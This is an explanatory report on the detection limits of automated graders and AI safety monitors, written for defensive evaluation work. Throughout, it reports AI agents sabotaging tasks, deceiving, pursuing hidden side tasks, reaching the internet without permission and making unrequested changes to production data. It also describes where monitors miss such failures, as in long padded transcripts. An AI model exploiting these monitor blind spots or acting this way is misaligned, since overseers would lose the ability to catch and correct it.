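# Detection limits of automated graders for rare and severe AI failures

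## What does it mean for an automated grader to miss a failure?

In this report, a grader is any model that labels or scores AI outputs. Researchers also call such models judges, monitors, scanners or safety classifiers. AI developers use graders to mark benchmark answers, search records of test runs for misbehaviour, and spot misuse of their products. A grader misses a failure when it passes an output that it should have flagged.

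A few missed failures often do little damage, since a benchmark score that is off by one percentage point is still useful. But severe failures are outputs or actions so harmful that even one undetected case matters, such as working instructions for a biological weapon or an AI agent breaking into a real company's computers. They are also rare, which makes a grader's misses hard to notice and count. A grader's detection limits, a term from laboratory measurement, describe how rare or faint a failure can become before the grader no longer detects it.

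### Why people cannot read everything

OpenAI alone has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Internal testing also produces a huge number of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly records of tests and training, for cases in which the company's Claude models had reached the internet without permission. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 4,000 working years to read them. Anthropic instead scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the scan. The search found the four serious incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

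An earlier, smaller search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four incidents. Anthropic relied on an AI agent to locate the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set from tests with internet access, which contained the fourth incident. That incident dated from January, but nobody discovered it until August, as Stan reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026). No grader wrongly passed the transcript, because it never reached the scan, but this still counts as a miss for anyone relying on the result.

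### How graders work and what they read

The simplest grader is a general-purpose language model prompted with instructions that describe the failure and the text to check. The model replies with a verdict, which can be more detailed than yes or no. For example, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding in it. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review it, with a one-sentence explanation.

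Developers can also turn a model into a trained classifier by fine-tuning it on labelled examples until it produces the right label or score directly. Neither training nor careful prompting makes a grader perfect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites some studies in which graders stayed inaccurate after prompt optimisation and others in which they stayed inaccurate after training to match human labels.

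While a language model processes a passage, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small model, sometimes only a weighted sum, that uses these numbers, rather than the text, to predict whether the passage is harmful. Probes add little cost because the monitored model computes the activations anyway. Having a second language model of similar ability read everything could double the cost, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the best performed about as well as prompted versions of the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

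Developers often chain a probe and a language model. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe clears everything that scores below a lower cut-off and flags everything above an upper one, and the language model decides the cases in between. With the language model handling about 8% of cases, the cascade made fewer errors than either part alone, though the error bars were wide. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found similar savings. For graders that were better than probes on their own, a cascade matched the grader's performance with a half to a third of the computation. However good the language model is, the cascade misses any failure that scores below the lower cut-off, because the probe doesn't pass it on.

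Graders may read a single answer, a whole conversation, or the transcript of an agent that worked through dozens of steps. Long texts are a problem for a basic probe because it averages its score over all tokens. If 50 tokens in a text of 100,000 are harmful, they get only 0.05% of the weight. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that pick out the highest-scoring tokens.

Cost can also limit how much of an AI agent's run a grader reads. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared ways of catching AI agents that sabotage their tasks. In BashArena, one of its two test environments, the graders that worked from the text alone scored only every fourth step and the last step of each run, to save money. The published results for those graders cover only the steps they scored, so a sabotaging step that they skipped counts as neither a catch nor a miss. To interpret a miss rate, one therefore needs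 to know its unit (step, run, conversation or answer) and whether the grader read every unit.

### The four outcomes

To identify a grader's mistakes, people compare its verdicts with reference labels, which are verdicts they treat as correct, usually from human experts. When each verdict is yes or no, the comparison has four possible outcomes.

| | Reference label: failure | Reference label: acceptable |
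|---|---|---|
| Grader flags it | true positive (a catch) | false positive (a false alarm) |
| Grader passes it | false negative (a miss) | true negative |

Sensitivity (Se) is the share of true failures that the grader flags. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of true failures that it passes, or 1 − Se. The false-positive rate (f) is the share of acceptable outputs that the grader flags. The base rate (p) is the true share of all outputs that are severe failures, and it does not depend on the grader. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are true failures.

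Sensitivity is the fraction of failures that the grader flags, while positive predictive value is the fraction of its flags that are failures. The two are easy to confuse, but a grader can do very well on one and very badly on the other.

Many graders produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms, so the choice depends on which errors the developer most wants to avoid. Kramár and colleagues, for example, set their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of both error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms from harmless traffic.

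Sometimes a grader has no usable threshold. *Telling FIBS* had graders give each step a suspicion score from 0 to 100, then measured how much sabotage each grader caught at a false-positive rate of 1%. One grader, built on the model Sol 6.1, caught none. Between 4.6% and 11.9% of the harmless steps either received the maximum score of 100 or hit a block, so the only way to keep false alarms to 1% was to flag no steps.

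Reference labels deserve as much suspicion as the grader. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat human judgement as the truth and assume that the humans agree or have a rule for settling disputes. Other studies use a second model as the reference. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment flags 78% of potentially harmful conversations at a 1% false-positive rate, and 94% of the high-priority ones, but their reference labels come from a stronger prompted classifier. Those figures are sensitivities relative to that classifier, so a harmful conversation that both graders pass doesn't lower either number.

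### A running example

Suppose a developer uses an automated grader to screen all of 10 million outputs, of which 100 (1 in 100,000) are severe failures. The grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Severe failures | Acceptable outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 | about 10,095 |
| Passed | 5 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,905 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

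The grader catches 95 failures and misses 5. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms, because 0.1% of nearly 10 million is a large number. Of the roughly 10,095 flags, 95 are real, which gives a positive predictive value of 0.94%. In general:

positive predictive value = (p × Se) / (p × Se + (1 − p) × f)

When failures are rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski works through a milder case in *Small hallucinations, big problems*, where language models search the news for an event that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening on a given day. If the models err 1% of the time in either direction, ten out of eleven alerts are false. The grader in the running example has a false-positive rate ten times lower, but the failures it is meant to detect are a hundred times rarer, so its flags are about ten times less likely to be real.

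This grader is still useful. Reading all 10 million outputs at a minute each would take one person more than 80 working years, while reading the 10,095 flagged outputs would take about a month. An output that the grader passes has about a 1 in 2 million chance of being a severe failure, down from 1 in 100,000 before grading.

After a month of review, the developer has 95 confirmed failures and many dismissed false alarms, but can't tell from that record that the grader missed five other failures. Those five are among almost 10 million passed outputs that nobody plans to read. Whether missing five is tolerable depends on how much harm each can do.

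### Screening and measuring

So far the grader's job has been screening, or trying to catch each failure. Developers also use graders for measurement, or estimating how common failures are. Machine-learning researchers treat this as a separate task called quantification. *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* (2018) explains that the obvious method of classifying every item and counting the labels tends to do poorly because developers tune most classifiers to get individual items right, not totals.

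The grader in the running example is good at screening outputs but gives a poor estimate of the failure rate. It flags about 0.101% of outputs, while the true failure rate is 0.001%, so treating the share of flagged outputs as the failure rate would overestimate it by a factor of about 100.

A grader can also estimate the failure rate correctly while missing many of the failures. If it misses 50 of the 100 severe failures and raises 50 false alarms, it still flags 100 outputs, so its estimate is exactly right. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) makes the general point that misclassifications can cancel out in a count. A false alarm about one output does nothing to stop the harm from another, so these errors don't cancel out in screening.

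Lee and colleagues give the algebra. Their formula counts correct answers; with failures as the thing counted, it becomes:

expected share flagged = p × Se + (1 − p) × f

The raw share equals the base rate p at every base rate only if the grader is perfect. For any other grader, it is correct only at the crossover p = f / (f + 1 − Se), too high below that rate and too low above it. In the running example, the crossover is about 2%. The grader would therefore measure a failure near that rate almost exactly but overestimate a rare one a hundredfold.

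If Se and f are known, one can solve the equation for p, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that Lee and colleagues adapt to language-model judges:

p = (share flagged − f) / (Se − f)

Here that means subtracting 0.1% from 0.100949% and dividing by 0.949, which gives back 0.001%. But the subtraction leaves only 0.000949%, so a small error in f can greatly change the result. If the developer's figure for f were one hundredth too high, at 0.101% instead of 0.100%, the estimated failure rate would drop to about zero.

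### Why accuracy and agreement hide misses

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that a grader labels correctly. When the reference labels come from people, accuracy is the rate of agreement with humans, which developers often use to describe a grader's quality. Accuracy is close to worthless for rare failures. If 100 of 10 million outputs are failures, a grader that flags nothing mislabels only those 100, so it is 99.999% accurate. The grader in the running example makes about 10,005 errors, so its accuracy is lower.

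| Grader | Failures missed, of 100 | False alarms | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example (Se 95%, f 0.1%) | 5 | about 10,000 | 99.90% | 0.02 |
| Higher threshold (Se 50%, f 0.01%) | 50 | about 1,000 | 99.99% | 0.09 |
| Flags nothing | 100 | 0 | 99.999% | 0 |

Accuracy rises down the table even as the misses increase from 5 to 50 to 100, because acceptable outputs outnumber failures by about 100,000 to 1 and so false alarms make up nearly all the errors. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, a common measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Kappa exposes the grader that flags nothing, but it ranks the grader that misses half the failures well above the one that misses a twentieth.

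Another popular summary is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable output. It averages over every threshold, including those that produce too many false alarms to be useful. A grader that scores every failure above 99% of acceptable outputs but below the remaining 1% has an AUROC of 99%, yet it catches no failures at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

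Having people label a larger random sample helps little when severe failures are this rare. A random sample of 10,000 from the 10 million outputs would contain 0.1 severe failures on average, and about nine in ten such samples would contain none. On a sample with none, a grader could agree with every human label and still have any sensitivity from 0 to 100%. Measuring sensitivity requires testing the grader on known failures, meaning outputs that already have a reference label of failure, and reporting the result separately from its performance on all other outputs.

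## What is a detection limit, and does a grader have one?

A grader's measured sensitivity depends on which known failures the developer includes in the test. A grader may flag nearly every answer that spells out how to make a weapon but few that only hint at it, so a single percentage partly reflects how many of each the developer collected. Chemists testing for traces of a substance have the same problem, since a test detects a large amount more often than a tiny one. They therefore report a detection limit, the smallest amount that the test detects reliably.

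### Currie's two levels

The standard definition of a detection limit goes back to a 1968 paper by the radiochemist Lloyd Currie. An instrument gives varying readings even on a blank, which is a sample with none of the substance in it. Chemists therefore declare the substance present only when a reading exceeds a cut-off, which Currie called the critical level. They usually set it so that only 5% of blank readings exceed it. The detection limit is the amount a sample must contain for its reading to exceed the critical level with a stated probability, usually 95%.

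NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, an account of the paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives Currie's working formulas. They assume that the average blank is well known and that readings follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, σ, at every amount. Measured upwards from the average blank:

critical level = 1.64σ

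detection limit = 3.29σ

The detection limit is twice the critical level because a sample whose true amount equals the critical level gives a reading above it only half the time. For only 5% of readings to fall below the critical level, the true amount has to be another 1.64σ higher.

Many chemists used one number for both the cut-off and the detection limit. *Nomenclature in evaluation of analytical methods* (1995), which Currie wrote for the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, describes a rule from spectroscopy that set both at three standard deviations. Under that rule, a blank causes a false alarm only about 0.15% of the time, but a sample at the supposed detection limit goes undetected half the time. When Currie applied eight published definitions of the detection limit to the same measurement, the resulting limits differed by a factor of nearly 1,000.

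That measurement was a 10-minute count of a radioactive source. The background was 20 counts a minute, so it alone gives about 200 counts. By Currie's formulas for counting, the chemist declares the source present if the total is more than about 23 counts above the background. But the source has to add about 49 counts on average to be detected 95% of the time.

The critical level is for judging a single result, while the detection limit describes the method. A grader's threshold for flagging is a critical level, and choosing one doesn't establish how faint a failure the grader can detect. *Nomenclature in evaluation of analytical methods* also warns that a result below the critical level doesn't show that the substance is absent. Likewise, a grader passing an output doesn't show that the output contains no failure.

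### Limits of blank, detection and quantitation

Medical laboratories use a version with three limits. The guideline is CLSI's *Evaluation of Detection Capability for Clinical Laboratory Measurement Procedures*, from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, and Armbruster and Pry (2008), in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*, explain the method:

limit of blank = mean of blanks + 1.645 × standard deviation of blanks

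limit of detection = limit of blank + 1.645 × standard deviation of low-concentration samples

The limit of blank is the cut-off, like Currie's critical level. The limit of detection marks what CLSI calls "yes/no" detection. The limit of quantitation is the lowest concentration at which the test also measures the amount well enough to meet goals the laboratory set beforehand. It can't be lower than the limit of detection.

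Suppose blank samples in a drug test read 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The limit of blank is 1.0 + 1.645 × 0.5, or about 1.8. If samples with a little of the drug have a standard deviation of 0.6, the limit of detection is about 2.8. If the laboratory's only goal for quantitation is a standard deviation of at most 20% of the amount, and it stays at 0.6, the limit of quantitation is 3.0.

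An older shortcut tested only blanks and set the detection limit two or three standard deviations above their mean reading. Armbruster and Pry quote a complaint that this "defines only the ability to measure nothing", because it doesn't check whether a sample with a little of the substance gives a higher reading. The guideline therefore requires tests on low-concentration samples too. It recommends that manufacturers use about 60 samples to establish each limit, and that laboratories use about 20 to verify the manufacturer's figures. If more than 5% of samples at the proposed limit of detection read below the limit of blank, the proposed limit is too low.

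AI developers can take the same shortcut. A developer who runs a grader on harmless traffic and reports a false-positive rate of 0.1% has tested only blanks. Adding a few obvious failures helps little, because the grader's detection limit lies among the subtle ones.

### Tests that answer only yes or no

Most graders, like many laboratory tests, return a verdict rather than an amount. A microbiologist who tests a portion of food for *Salmonella* may learn only whether the bacteria grew. To find the detection limit, the laboratory adds bacteria to many portions at several known doses and plots the share that test positive against the dose. The result is a probability-of-detection curve, and microbiologists often quote the detection limit as the dose at which half the portions test positive.

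Even a test that can find a single cell has such a curve, because a portion of lightly contaminated food may contain no cells. If cells fall into portions at random, an average of 0.7 cells per portion gives 50% positives and an average of 3 gives 95%. NIST also reports a detection limit of 3 counts for a radioactivity counter with no background. The reason is the same, since one count is enough for detection but a weak source may produce none during the measurement.

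Aircraft engineers draw the curve for cracks. They prepare metal parts with cracks of known length, have inspectors examine them, and record which cracks the inspectors find. They then fit a curve to the results to estimate the probability of detection at each length. Because a limited number of cracks leaves the curve uncertain, they also calculate a lower 95% confidence bound on it. The length at which this bound reaches 90% is called a90/95. Engineers can say with 95% confidence that inspectors find cracks of this length at least 90% of the time. A simpler test supports the same claim for a single crack size, without a curve, if inspectors find 29 out of 29 cracks of that size.

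Inspectors often find much smaller cracks, but safety depends on the largest crack they might miss. Maintenance planners can assume that a crack of about that size escaped the last inspection and schedule the next inspection before the crack could grow to a dangerous length.

In chemistry, Liteanu and Rica worked out a similar method for finding a detection limit from a test's misses. *Nomenclature in evaluation of analytical methods* describes the procedure. The chemist records how often the test misses the substance at each of several amounts, then interpolates to the amount it misses 5% of the time. This takes many samples. The chemist doesn't have to assume anything about how readings scatter, but does have to assume that more of the substance never makes detection less likely.

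### Two limits for a grader

A grader has two detection limits, one for single outputs and one for batches. The item detection limit is the least obvious failure that the grader flags with a stated probability, such as 95%. The rate detection limit is the lowest base rate of failures in a batch that a developer can distinguish from the grader's false alarms.

For the rate limit, the batch corresponds to the sample, the failures to the substance, and the false alarms to the background counts. A grader can have an excellent item limit and a poor rate limit, because it may flag every failure, however faint, but also raise so many false alarms that rare failures can't be distinguished from them.

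The item limit needs known failures at several levels of explicitness. Say that people rate each failure from 1 (barely hinted at) to 5 (stated outright), and that the grader then gives its verdict on each one. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a curve to yes-or-no data, draws a straight line through the log-odds of a flag, ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that the grader flags the failure. Suppose that the fit, with s for explicitness, is:

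log-odds of a flag = −4 + 2s

| Explicitness (s) | Log-odds of a flag | Probability of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 12% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% |
| 5 | 6 | 99.8% |

A 95% probability corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94. Solving for s gives an item detection limit of about 3.5. This grader would have a sensitivity of 99% on a test set divided equally between levels 4 and 5, but 31% on one divided equally between levels 1 and 2. Both figures are correct and can be calculated from the curve, but a reader who sees only one can't predict the other.

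The value 3.5 is a best estimate, like a crack length given without its confidence bound. If the developer fitted the line to 20 known failures at each level (100 in total), the lower 95% confidence bound on the curve would reach 95% only at about s = 4.2. With 200 at each level, it would reach 95% at about s = 3.7.

A detection limit also applies only to one particular set-up. *Nomenclature in evaluation of analytical methods* states that nobody can specify a detection limit without defining the whole measurement process, from interfering substances to data analysis. For a grader, that includes the model, the prompt, the threshold and the kind of text. *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026), by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that also sells monitoring software, gives some idea of the prompt's effect. Apollo removed parts of a long prompt that told three models how to score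 coding agents' transcripts for severity from 1 to 10. Without the rubric that explained each score, the models ranked transcripts about as well as before, but their average error rose by 0.08 points. Without instructions to reason step by step, it rose by 0.25. These shifts are small, but a developer who edits a prompt and keeps the old threshold may move the detection limit without noticing.

### What counts as a blank

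A good blank resembles a real sample except that it lacks the substance being measured. Armbruster and Pry specify blanks that are commutable with patient specimens, meaning they behave the same way in the test. For a grader, a good blank is an acceptable output with the same kind of task, tools, topic and length as the failures. Answers to questions about the weather make poor blanks for a grader that looks for cyberattacks, because they would score so low that the developer would set the threshold too low. Ordinary security work would then set off constant false alarms.

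Some AI researchers already use suitable blanks. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, some agents do only a main task while others also pursue a hidden side task. METR sets the grader's threshold so that it flags 5% of the innocent runs. This threshold is a limit of blank, although METR does not use that term. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) match blanks and failures more closely. They take the transcript of an agent that pays a user's debts and insert a violation, such as a payment to an email address with one letter changed. The same transcript without the violation serves as the blank.

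The formulas with 1.645 assume a normal distribution, which grader scores seldom follow, since they tend to bunch at whole numbers or at the ends of the scale. Laboratories can avoid this assumption by ranking their blank results. *Analytical performance of reagent for assaying tau protein in human plasma* ranks 60 blank results from lowest to highest and takes the value at position 57.5 (0.95 × 60 + 0.5), halfway between the 57th and 58th. The same rule works for grader scores, but 60 blanks aren't enough for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, because the position would be 60.4 (0.999 × 60 + 0.5), which is beyond the highest result. A developer would need at least 500 blanks to place that threshold, and many more to place it precisely.

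The scatter in a grader's scores also has a different source from the scatter in a chemist's measurements. A chemist who measures the same sample again gets a new random error, but a grader that rereads the same text often makes the same mistake. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) found that repeated scoring by the same model barely improved accuracy for most models, because averaging removes random noise but not a model's bias. Averaging scores from different models worked better. So a grader with a 95% detection rate at some level of explicitness flags about 95% of the failures at that level, but each failure doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being caught on every reading. The grader will probably miss the same 5% again.

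### Severity and visibility

Currie's distinction between the cut-off and the detection limit applies to graders too, and they also need to be tested on faint failures as well as blanks. The link between amount and signal is harder to apply. More of a substance normally gives a stronger signal, and a more explicit failure should too. But developers mostly care about severity, and a more severe failure is not necessarily easier to detect. One sabotaged line in a password-checking program can do far more damage than an openly hostile answer, and it is much harder to spot.

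*Nomenclature in evaluation of analytical methods* gives a parallel example. Suppose that radon gas escapes before earthquakes, and that a society wants warning of every earthquake strong enough to cause an unacceptable loss. That loss determines the magnitude the warning system must detect, but the instruments' detection limit is a concentration of radon. Comparing the two requires a calibration curve that converts radon concentration into magnitude. Graders would need a similar curve that converts severity into visibility. Nobody has a general one, and if an AI hid its worst actions most carefully, visibility would fall as severity rose.

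Apollo's July 2026 study tested how well models judge severity. The researchers had an AI agent insert failures, such as leaked credentials and unauthorised deletions, into real coding sessions. Sixteen models then scored 2,904 transcripts on a scale from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic). The best single model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference labels, where 1 would mean perfect agreement on how the transcripts rank by severity.

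Graders could still badly misjudge individual cases. In one transcript, a user asked an agent only to fix a bug and write tests, but it ran the full production pipeline and made hard-to-reverse changes to production data. The reference severity was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified the violation but scored it 2, partly because the fix was right and the pipeline had finished without errors. Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 5 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. With a threshold of 6, both Claude models would have passed it. The violation was explicit enough that even the model that scored it lowest had found it, so explicitness alone can't predict what a grader will flag when the grader also has to judge how much the failure matters.

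Apollo Research's later *Announcing Watcher Live* reports flag rates by severity for a commercial grader that checks a coding agent's actions and can block them. Apollo tested it on 1,965 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command, with inserted failures across the whole severity scale. At a threshold of 6, the default version flagged none of the calls at severities 1 to 3, 92.9% of those at 8 to 10, and all of those at 9 and 10. All the misses in the 8 to 10 group were therefore at level 8, so detection reaches 95% between levels 8 and 9, more than two levels above the threshold. A perfect grader would flag everything above the threshold and nothing below it. Apollo Research attributes the more gradual rise in the real flag rate to noisy labels, unclear boundaries and the models' limited abilities.

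Severe failures were easier to catch in this test, but the test's design favours that result. Apollo's rubric bases severity largely on what a transcript can show, such as whether data left the company or whether anyone could undo a deletion. Models also produced most of the labels, after Apollo had compared their judgements with more than 100 actions labelled by hand. If sabotage looked like routine work, these models could give it a low label and the grader could give it a low score, and then it wouldn't count as a severe miss. There is also little evidence about the top of the scale, because catastrophic failures are hard to insert plausibly. In the July study, only 45 of the 2,904 transcripts had a reference severity of 10.

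### Long transcripts

Harmless steps around a failure can make it harder to detect, somewhat as background radiation can hide a weak source. Martin and Roger, in *Classifier Context Rot*, measured this effect by adding harmless coding activity to transcripts in which an agent disables a firewall. They first adjusted the graders' prompts so that each grader flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the dangerous action, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed it 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts.

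The dangerous action was the same in both versions, so as a single step it was equally explicit. A detection limit measured on short transcripts would therefore be too optimistic for long ones, just as a limit measured in pure water can be too optimistic for blood. Position also mattered. *Classifier Context Rot* reports that adding 500,000 harmless tokens before the transcript and 100,000 after it reduced detection to 5% for a model without extended thinking, while Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did much better. In a separate test with more obvious attacks, such as a command that sends the user's data to an outside address, graders also missed more in long transcripts. Inserting reminders to look for malicious actions after every tool call helped with the obvious attacks but not with the subtle ones. Grading the transcript at several points also helped, because the attack was then more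 recent at the time of grading.

Length can also raise the scores of the blanks. Yang and colleagues had Claude models score the payment transcripts for suspicion from 1 to 5, then compared the average score of transcripts with a violation to that of their harmless twins. With a standard prompt, the difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to nearly zero in transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens, so raising the threshold to avoid false alarms would also have missed the violations. The researchers restored a gap of more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation by having one model extract a short list of relevant facts and another judge only that list.

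A longer run can be easier to grade. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) found that a model trained to control its visible reasoning was generally easier to catch doing a side task when the run was longer. An agent that spends longer on a forbidden task may leave more evidence of it, whereas padding adds only harmless steps. A test of how length affects grading therefore has to specify what makes the transcript long.

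### Failures with no detection limit

An item detection limit exists only if the grader's detection rate eventually reaches 95% as failures become more explicit. Some failures that people can recognise score below any usable threshold. *Using chunked monitoring to detect deception* compared graders that read whole transcripts with graders that read them in pieces. Both kinds of grader gave scores of about 0 to every example in two categories of deception, although people who reviewed the examples could see the deception in the text. Graders that can't distinguish such failures from blanks need a better prompt, a better model or some other change, because lowering the threshold would flag nearly everything.

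In other cases the transcript contains no evidence to find. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives the example of an assistant that serves several customers and tells one of them another's delivery address. If the address looks ordinary, neither a person nor a model can tell from that conversation alone that it belongs to someone else. Xu describes how visible such leaks are with total variation distance (TV), which is 0 when transcripts with and without leaks have identical distributions and 1 when the two never overlap. For any grader that reads one transcript:

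balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and the share of acceptable outputs that the grader passes. When the total variation distance (TV) is 0, no grader can score above 50%, the same as guessing.

Xu then raised the TV by making a growing share of the leaks obviously wrong, such as a blood type where the customer had asked for an address. This changes how many leaks are visible rather than how visible each one is, so the results don't form an item detection curve. They do show that graders can fail to use much of the available evidence. At a TV of 1, a 20-line program that checked whether the value belonged to the right field caught every leak without a false alarm, while nine language models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged a balanced accuracy of 60.9%. In a comparison of prompts, telling the models to check whether the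 value was of the right kind raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

That instruction made no difference to how well the models detected leaks that left no trace. On those leaks, they reached 90.0% when Xu gave them a second run of the same request, with only the other customer's data changed, and a rule for comparing the two answers, but stayed at 50.4% when they had to imagine the second run.

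## What is the lowest failure rate a grader can tell from its own false alarms?

Suppose a developer wants to tell, from the number of flags alone, whether a batch of outputs contains any severe failures. Even a batch with none produces some flags, so the developer has to judge whether there are more than false alarms would explain. The rate detection limit is the lowest base rate of severe failures at which the number of flags would reliably exceed what false alarms would explain.

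### What the flags consist of

The expected share flagged is Se × p + f × (1 − p), where the first term comes from real failures and the second from false alarms. The table applies this formula to the grader in the running example, which has 95% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate.

| Base rate | Expected share flagged | Flags that are real failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.05% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.195% | 49% |
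| 0.01% | 0.109% | 9% |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 0.101% | 0.9% |
| 0 | 0.100% | 0% |

The share flagged falls roughly in line with the base rate between the first two rows but hardly changes between the last two. Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) describe the same lower limit in a survey of coronavirus antibodies in *When Bayes goes bad*. The expected share of positive tests can't fall below the false-positive rate, however rare the antibodies are. When they are very rare, the test's sensitivity has almost no effect on the gap between the measured rate and the true one.

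Pinterest has language models label a daily sample of posts to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. They therefore tune their prompts mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum. They also treat a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until experts have checked the posts that contributed most to it.

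### If the developer knows the false-positive rate exactly

Currie's formulas for radioactive counts carry over directly, with false alarms as the background. Screening n outputs produces about n × f false alarms, and if the grader's errors on different outputs are independent, that number varies between batches with a standard deviation of about √(n × f). Counting flags above the expected number of false alarms:

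critical level = 1.64 × √(n × f)

detection limit = 2.71 + 3.29 × √(n × f)

The 2.71 allows for random variation in the number of failures caught, and it matters only when false alarms are few.

In the running example, the developer expects 10,000 false alarms, with a standard deviation of 100. The critical level is about 164 extra flags, and the detection limit is about 332. Each failure adds an average of Se − f = 0.949 flags, rather than Se, because it replaces an acceptable output that the grader might also have flagged. So 332 extra flags correspond to about 350 failures in 10 million outputs, or a base rate of about 1 in 29,000.

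The batch contains 100 real failures, which add only 95 flags, less than one standard deviation of the number of false alarms. The total would exceed the critical level in about one batch in four, compared with one in twenty if there were no failures, so a developer who looks only at the total will usually see nothing unusual.

Leaving out the small constant, the formula for the limit becomes:

rate detection limit ≈ 3.29 × √(f / n) / (Se − f)

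To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, the developer could screen about 120 million outputs instead of 10 million, or cut the false-positive rate from 0.1% to about 0.008%. Improving sensitivity would barely help, because even a grader that caught every failure would have a limit of about 1 in 30,000.

### If the developer has to estimate it

In practice, the developer has to estimate f by running the grader on outputs that people have already labelled acceptable and counting how many it flags. With 10,000 such outputs, the expected number of flags is 10 and the standard deviation is about 3, so the estimate of f will typically be off by about 0.03 percentage points. Across 10 million outputs, an error of that size amounts to about 3,200 false alarms, more than 30 times the number of flags that the real failures add.

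If r is the number of labelled acceptable outputs, the detection limit in flags becomes:

detection limit = 2.71 + 3.29 × √(n × f × (1 + n / r))

When r equals n, the multiplier rises from 3.29 to 4.65, the figure NIST gives for a chemist who measures one blank alongside each sample. In the running example, r is a thousand times smaller than n, which raises the limit to about 10,400 extra flags, or a base rate of roughly 1 in 1,000. The labelled set contains only about ten false alarms, so the normal approximation behind the formula is rough, and the figures in the last column below are only rough estimates.

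| Outputs screened | Limit if f is known | Limit with 1 million labelled acceptable outputs | Limit with 10,000 labelled acceptable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 850 |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,900 | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 900 |
| 10 million | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 910 |
| 100 million | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 910 |

Screening a thousand times more outputs changes almost nothing in the last column. More screening averages out random variation in the number of false alarms, but any error in the estimate of f applies equally to every output, so the resulting error in the expected number of false alarms grows in proportion to the batch. Only more labelled acceptable outputs reduce this error. Even with unlimited screening, the developer would need about 120 million of them to detect a base rate of 1 in 100,000.

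Epidemiologists faced this problem early in the coronavirus pandemic. A Stanford team tested a sample of people in Santa Clara County, California, and 1.5% were positive. The team's 95% interval for the infection rate was 0.7% to 1.8%. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) reanalysed the data, allowing the test's error rates to vary between laboratories, and found a wider interval, 0.3% to 2.4%.

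### Correcting the flag rate

The Rogan-Gladen correction, (flag rate − f) / (Se − f), gives the true failure rate on average if Se and f are known exactly. Here is what happens in the running example when f is estimated from 10,000 labelled acceptable outputs and everything else equals its expected value.

| False alarms among the 10,000 | Estimated f | Corrected number of failures in the batch |
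|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 2,207 |
| 9 | 0.09% | 1,154 |
| 10 | 0.10% | 100 |
| 11 | 0.11% | −954 |
| 12 | 0.12% | −2,008 |

One more or one fewer false alarm in the labelled set changes the estimated number of failures by about 1,050, while the true number is 100. The developer would find 11 or more false alarms about 42% of the time, and would then calculate a negative number of failures in the batch.

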